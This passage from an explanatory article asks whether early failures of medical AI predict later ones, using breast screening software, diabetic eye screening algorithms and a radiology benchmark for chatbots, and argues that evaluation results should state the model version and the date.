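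Bin Tareaf and colleagues also blame the choice of model. The median randomised trial in their data tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. In 62% of the trials, the model belonged to a family that its developer no longer updated. Among papers on families still being updated, trials were no further behind than other studies.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. A model family may have been current when a trial began and discontinued by the time the results came out, so a trial could end up in the discontinued group because it was slow. The comparison of current families also included only 22 trials. Trial length probably explains some of the delay, and the choice of model some of the rest.

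Whatever the cause of a long study, its authors can still write that a result is from 2024. They can sometimes also update it with little extra work. Iacono recommends keeping the original analysis and rerunning a small, justified selection of cases on a newer model before publication. Only three of the 40 records clearly included a rerun. The selection should include cases that the old model got right as well as cases it got wrong, because on the wrong ones alone the new model could only match or beat it. A trial in which doctors used the model with patients would be much harder to repeat.

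Another defence is that many people use older or cheaper models. Patients with free chatbot accounts don't get the most capable model with every feature, so testing the free version is the right way to study what they are told. Gringras and Salahshoor agree that a paper can be about a cheap model if it says so. They planned to measure how far the tested models were from the best reasonably priced one, but did not, so it remains unclear how far the models in the literature are from those people use. The defence is weak for a 2026 paper on GPT-3.5, which few patients were probably still using.

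The last defence is that a general warning can be right even if the evidence is old. Iacono expects claims about accuracy, rankings and what AI can or can't do to go out of date quickly, but thinks findings about people and institutions may last longer. For example, a finding that doctors accept a chatbot's wrong answer when it sounds confident would still be useful after the chatbot improved, though a new model could change how often this happens.

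A single failure is enough to justify a general warning that hospitals should test any chatbot before relying on it, but not a claim that no chatbot can diagnose patients.

### Rewriting one conclusion

Gringras and Salahshoor describe an imaginary but typical paper from 2026. The researchers give GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, a set of diagnostic questions, without reasoning, web search or other tools. They conclude in the abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis.

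Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it or a similar model. Iacono recommends giving the exact version, the date and the settings, and using the past tense. With invented figures, the conclusion might then read:

> In March 2026, GPT-4o mini correctly diagnosed 52 of 100 written cases (95% confidence interval 42% to 62%), without reasoning or web search. Doctors correctly diagnosed 71 of the same cases. We did not select the cases for difficulty. We did not test the stronger models that were available. GPT-4o mini should not be used in this way to diagnose patients without a doctor's review.

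The real paper would also give the full version name. The new conclusion is longer, but it still contains a clear warning, and it will remain true when better models appear. It covers the three core items of the VERSIO-AI checklist.

To make a claim about language models in general, the researchers need a broader test. They could run the same 100 cases on several models, including the strongest available, with reasoning and web search switched on. If all of them did worse than the doctors, the abstract could say that none of the models tested in March 2026, including the strongest available, matched the doctors on these cases. If any model did as well as the doctors, the original headline would be wrong.

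## Have past failures predicted what later systems could do?

A carefully dated conclusion describes how one system performed, but readers can't tell from it whether the task is too hard for AI or was only too hard for that system. Later tests sometimes help answer that question. Researchers have tested newer systems on tasks where early ones failed, in breast screening, diabetic eye disease and the reading of difficult scans by chatbots.

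### Breast screening

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms. The software marks suspicious areas on the X-ray, and a radiologist decides whether each one needs a closer look. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD on less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying more for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

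*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin, Carney and colleagues, 2007) was the first large study of CAD in everyday practice, and it came out in the middle of that boom. It used the records of 222,135 women screened between 1998 and 2002 at 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted CAD during those years. At those seven, the cancer detection rate rose only from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms, but NEJM Clinician reports that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. According to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), the researchers estimated that for each extra woman diagnosed because of CAD, doctors recalled 156 healthy women for more tests and did 14 unnecessary biopsies.

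The study covered a period when radiologists were still learning to use CAD and many clinics still used film. Lehman and colleagues therefore compared digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, 495,818 read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference.

The 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this subgroup, and the mammograms were not randomly assigned. But the result fits the 2004 trial in which specialists overlooked cancers that the software had not marked.

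CAD had looked good in early studies because they took place in laboratories and measured how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms. Lehman and colleagues calculate what the same ability would add in a clinic. Without software, radiologists find four or five cancers per 1,000 women. The most optimistic estimate was that CAD would add 20%, or one more cancer. To find it, the radiologist would have to act on the correct mark and dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false ones on the mammograms of those 1,000 women.

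#### What readers could conclude in 2007

The data in 2007 gave clinics good reason to stop adopting CAD until somebody showed that it helped women. They did not support the conclusion that software would never help, and Fenton didn't draw it. He told NIH that new studies might improve the software. Ferris Hall, a Boston radiologist who wrote the accompanying editorial, called the results "a substantial hit to this technology" but perhaps not its end, according to MDedge. He agreed that CAD needed larger trials, though he thought new technology might make them "quickly passé". Fenton was firmer by 2015. After Lehman's results came out, he asked Congress to end Medicare payment for CAD and wanted society to delay broad investment in new medical technology until large tests had shown that it worked.

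Even the older software didn't fail at every job. In British breast screening, two people normally read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports an English trial of 31,057 women, most of whom had their mammograms read both by two people and by one person using computer-aided detection (CAD). The two readers found 199 of the 227 cancers, and the single reader with CAD found 198 but recalled about five more women per 1,000.

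This result is hard to reconcile with the American finding that CAD did not help a single reader. Readers in a trial may follow the procedure more carefully than busy radiologists do in routine work, or the English centres may have used the software differently. Either way, anyone who knew both results in 2008 should have blamed the way clinics used CAD as well as the software.

#### MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial tested much newer software, which Femtech Insider identifies as ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, with two radiologists reading each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software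 gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious spots, as CAD had done.

In earlier reports from the trial, screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. The final results add interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. These cancers tend to be aggressive, so a good screening programme has few of them. The AI group had 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) and the other group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000).

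The researchers set out to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI narrowly passed. With a limit of 15%, the same data would have been inconclusive. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, which is the best single estimate, but the data also fit anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Some of the extra cancers that screening finds would never have harmed the patient, and a clear fall in interval cancers would be evidence that AI was finding the dangerous ones.

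| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Older CAD, United States: sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Older CAD, United States: specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| MASAI, Sweden: sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| MASAI, Sweden: specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Figures can be compared only within a row. The American researchers followed women for at most a year, while the Swedish researchers followed theirs for about two, which gave missed cancers more time to appear and lowered the Swedish sensitivity. American radiologists also recalled far more women.

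The 2007 study was not wrong, but it was a mistake to conclude from it that software could not improve breast screening, as the Swedish MASAI trial showed 19 years later. MASAI changed both the software and the reading procedure, compared the result with two readers instead of one, and did not test the older CAD, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from better software. It shows that one product helped in one country's programme, and it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results by early 2026, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

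Two lessons from the American studies still hold. The usefulness of detection software depends largely on its false alarms, and its performance at marking cancers on selected images is a poor guide to its effect in a clinic. The MASAI trial measured both benefits and false alarms in routine screening, which is the kind of test Fenton had asked for.

### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Screening programmes photograph patients' eyes every year or two, and trained graders look for damage that needs treatment. IDx-DR, which caught 87% of cases in its 2018 trial, was an early attempt to automate the grading.

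In 2021 a team led by Aaron Lee, an ophthalmologist at the University of Washington, published a comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 retinal images from US veterans. The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. The team did not disclose which vendor's algorithm got which score.

Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, later tested eight products on the photographs from 202,886 consecutive screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022. The vendors had not trained on these images and could not see the human grades. The reference standard was the final grade after review by up to three human graders. Lee was also an author of this paper, but this time the researchers named each product beside its scores.

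| Product | Flagged, of visits with disease needing referral | Flagged, of visits with no retinopathy | Flagged, of all visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt 3.0.0 | 98.2% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 89.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 87.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
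| Retmarker | 83.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

The products would work as a filter, with human graders looking only at the flagged visits. NEC's product would have spared the graders about a quarter of the visits, but it missed about 300 of the 24,479 visits with disease needing referral. MONA's would have spared them more than three quarters, but it missed about 3,900.

Different thresholds explain only part of this trade-off. EyeArt and DRISTi flagged almost the same share of visits, yet EyeArt caught 98% of the disease needing referral, while DRISTi caught 87%. OphtAI caught slightly more than DRISTi and raised a third as many false alarms among people with healthy eyes.

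Most of the missed patients were in the mildest group referred under English rules, those with slight retinopathy at the centre of the retina. The eight products each caught between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases of the most dangerous form, in which new blood vessels grow. Human graders had caught 96.4% of active cases of this form on their first look, over a longer period. Rudnicka and colleagues concluded that the products matched or outperformed these graders on the more severe disease.

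DRISTi's false alarm rate also depended on patients' age. Among patients who did not need referral, it wrongly flagged 25% of visits by those aged 30 to 44 and 66% of visits by those aged 75 or over. It would be much less useful to a clinic with many elderly patients than its average results suggest.

#### Did the products improve?

Scores ranged from 51% to 86% in the 2021 comparison and from 84% to 99% in the 2025 one, but these figures can't show that the systems improved. The 2021 photographs came from American veterans, who are mostly men, while the 2025 ones came from an English programme for everyone aged 12 or over, where 47% of those screened were women. The comparisons also used different human graders and tested different products. Because the 2021 scores are anonymous, outsiders can't match any of them to a product in the later list.

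MONA's measured sensitivity depended on how the study counted unreadable photographs, and even more on how it defined disease. MONA caught 84.2% of the visits needing referral when the study excluded those with unreadable photographs, and 75.2% when it counted them as cases MONA should have flagged. England does not refer patients who have only mild retinopathy away from the centre of the retina, and MONA flagged 44.1% of those. If the study had counted any retinopathy as disease, the same answers would have given a sensitivity of about 59%, near the bottom of the 2021 range.

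Vendors also chose whether to take part in the English test. Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25 and gave them 15 months to submit their software, and eight did. Google and the maker of IDx-DR were among the 17 that did not, though some of the 17 may have been ineligible because the list included products that might not have had the European certificate. If vendors with weak products were more likely to stay away, the range of 84% to 99% makes the market look better than it is.

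In 2021 a reader could rightly have concluded that algorithms for this task differed enormously, and that a clinic should not buy one without seeing that algorithm's results. The English study supports this. The gap between best and worst sensitivity was smaller there, at 15 points, but the gap in false alarm rates was 57 points. A reader would have been wrong to conclude that software could not do the job, even from the data available at the time, because the best algorithm reached 86% sensitivity and IDx-DR had passed its trial three years before.

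### Chatbots reading difficult scans

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) is a benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. For the first version, described in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans from radiologists at several institutions. Two experienced radiologists chose 50 cases that were hard for people but had a single clear diagnosis. Some other benchmark makers instead keep the questions that a particular model gets wrong.

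Four qualified radiologists, four trainees and five chatbots each gave one diagnosis per case. An exact answer earned one point, and a partly correct answer earned half a point. The researchers ran each chatbot three times in reasoning mode on its public website between 4 and 12 August 2025, and recorded the dates.

| Reader | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 75–90% |
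| Trainees | 45% | 39–52% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 14–33% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% |

The paper appeared in September. On 20 November the same team published *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Google's new model scored 51% through a website and an average of 57% over three runs through the programming interface. The cases, prompt wording and scoring were unchanged, and the team had kept the cases private, so this comparison is much cleaner than those for breast and eye screening.

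In one example, GPT-5 had failed to locate an inflamed appendix on a scan, alternated between two other bowel conditions and settled on a wrong diagnosis. Given the same scan, Gemini 3.0 Pro found the appendix, described the swelling around it, ruled out several similar conditions and gave the right diagnosis.

A score of 51% on 50 cases has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the model could be better than the trainees or a little worse. The title therefore slightly overstates the result. The improvement over the previous Gemini, which scored 29% four months earlier, is harder to attribute to chance.

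The conclusion in September 2025 that chatbots were worse than trainee radiologists at hard cases was therefore out of date by November. Datta and colleagues had been more careful, naming the versions, giving the dates and writing of "present limitations". Their warning against using the models without supervision still held after the new result, because scores of 51% and 57% were far below the radiologists' 83%.

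#### Version 2.0

The first version's prompt told the models to state one diagnosis without expressing uncertainty, a weakness that none of these scores reflect. A doctor using a chatbot needs to know which answers to distrust, and this prompt kept the models from marking any answer as a guess.

The second version, from July 2026, measures this. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the CRASH Lab tested 16 models on 200 cases. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A correct answer given with high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer given with the same confidence lost as many points, and "I don't know" scored zero.

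The maximum score for 200 cases is 2,000, or ten points a case. A reader who is right and fully confident on 100 cases and admits ignorance on the rest scores 1,000. A reader who answers all 200 with full confidence and gets 130 right and 70 wrong makes more correct diagnoses but scores only 600, because each confident wrong answer loses ten points.

The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, nearly level with the radiologists, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to hand over to a human. Several models would have done much better if they had declined to answer more often. This problem was worst among open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models with medical training. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

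Gemini was at least 26 points behind the radiologists on the first version of the test and nearly matched them on the second. Both results came from a November 2025 model, so the smaller gap probably reflects a change in the test. The new cases may suit AI better, or the new panel of radiologists may have been weaker. The option to say "I don't know" could also have lowered the radiologists' raw accuracy, because people who decline to guess miss out on occasional correct guesses. Because the test changed, the 30% from September 2025 and the 758 points from July 2026 aren't comparable either.

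The lab plans to add new models as they come out. The July ranking should therefore carry its date, like the first one.

### A failure that still stands

On hard scans, general-purpose models had not caught up with radiologists by July 2026. The scores from September 2025 are obsolete, and the finding that the models were worse than trainees held for two months. But the models were behind the experts in all three rounds of testing, and in the latest round the main cause was overconfidence. Better image reading alone would not fix this, because a model can learn to recognise more diseases and still be just as confident when it is wrong.

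The history of the first version is a reason to doubt that this will last. *Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology*, a 2026 study of brain and spine imaging, notes that these models have improved consistently on medical benchmarks from one generation to the next, but that it is uncertain whether they are approaching expert level. Both observations fit RadLE, where the gap in raw accuracy appears to have nearly closed but the gap in judgement has not.

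A negative result can also go unchallenged because people stop attempting the task. The 2022 study of coughs and voices found that AI was worse at detecting COVID-19 than a symptom questionnaire. If few teams try again, that result will remain the most recent, but the evidence for it won't be any stronger. A reader who finds an old failure and no newer results should check whether later systems also failed or nobody tested any.

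### Three cases are not a sample

These three histories are well documented because the tasks matter to many people, companies kept investing in them, and researchers kept testing the resulting systems. They are therefore a poor guide to early failures in general. A task that developers abandoned after one bad result would have no later test, so it could not have been included here.

Suppose later systems overturn only four in ten early failures. Three failures picked at random would all be overturned about 6% of the time, but three picked only from tasks with a celebrated later success would all be overturned every time. Only one of these three is a clear reversal on the original question, because MASAI tested a different procedure from the American studies and the two eye comparisons can't show whether anything improved.

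The time before a negative result becomes outdated varies too much for a rule of thumb. Breast screening took 19 years to go from the first large negative study to the final results of a successful randomised trial, while RadLE's finding about trainees held for about two months. Part of this difference comes from the tests rather than the technology. Running a chatbot on 50 stored scans takes days, but a screening trial needs tens of thousands of women and years of follow-up, so breast screening software may have become useful long before anyone could prove it.

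To learn how often failures predict what later systems can do, researchers would have to start with the failures, for example by listing every negative test of a diagnostic AI published in 2018 and searching for later tests of the same task. They would need to count the tasks where a later system succeeded, those where later systems also failed, and those that nobody tested again. A search for success stories leaves out the last group, which may well be the largest.
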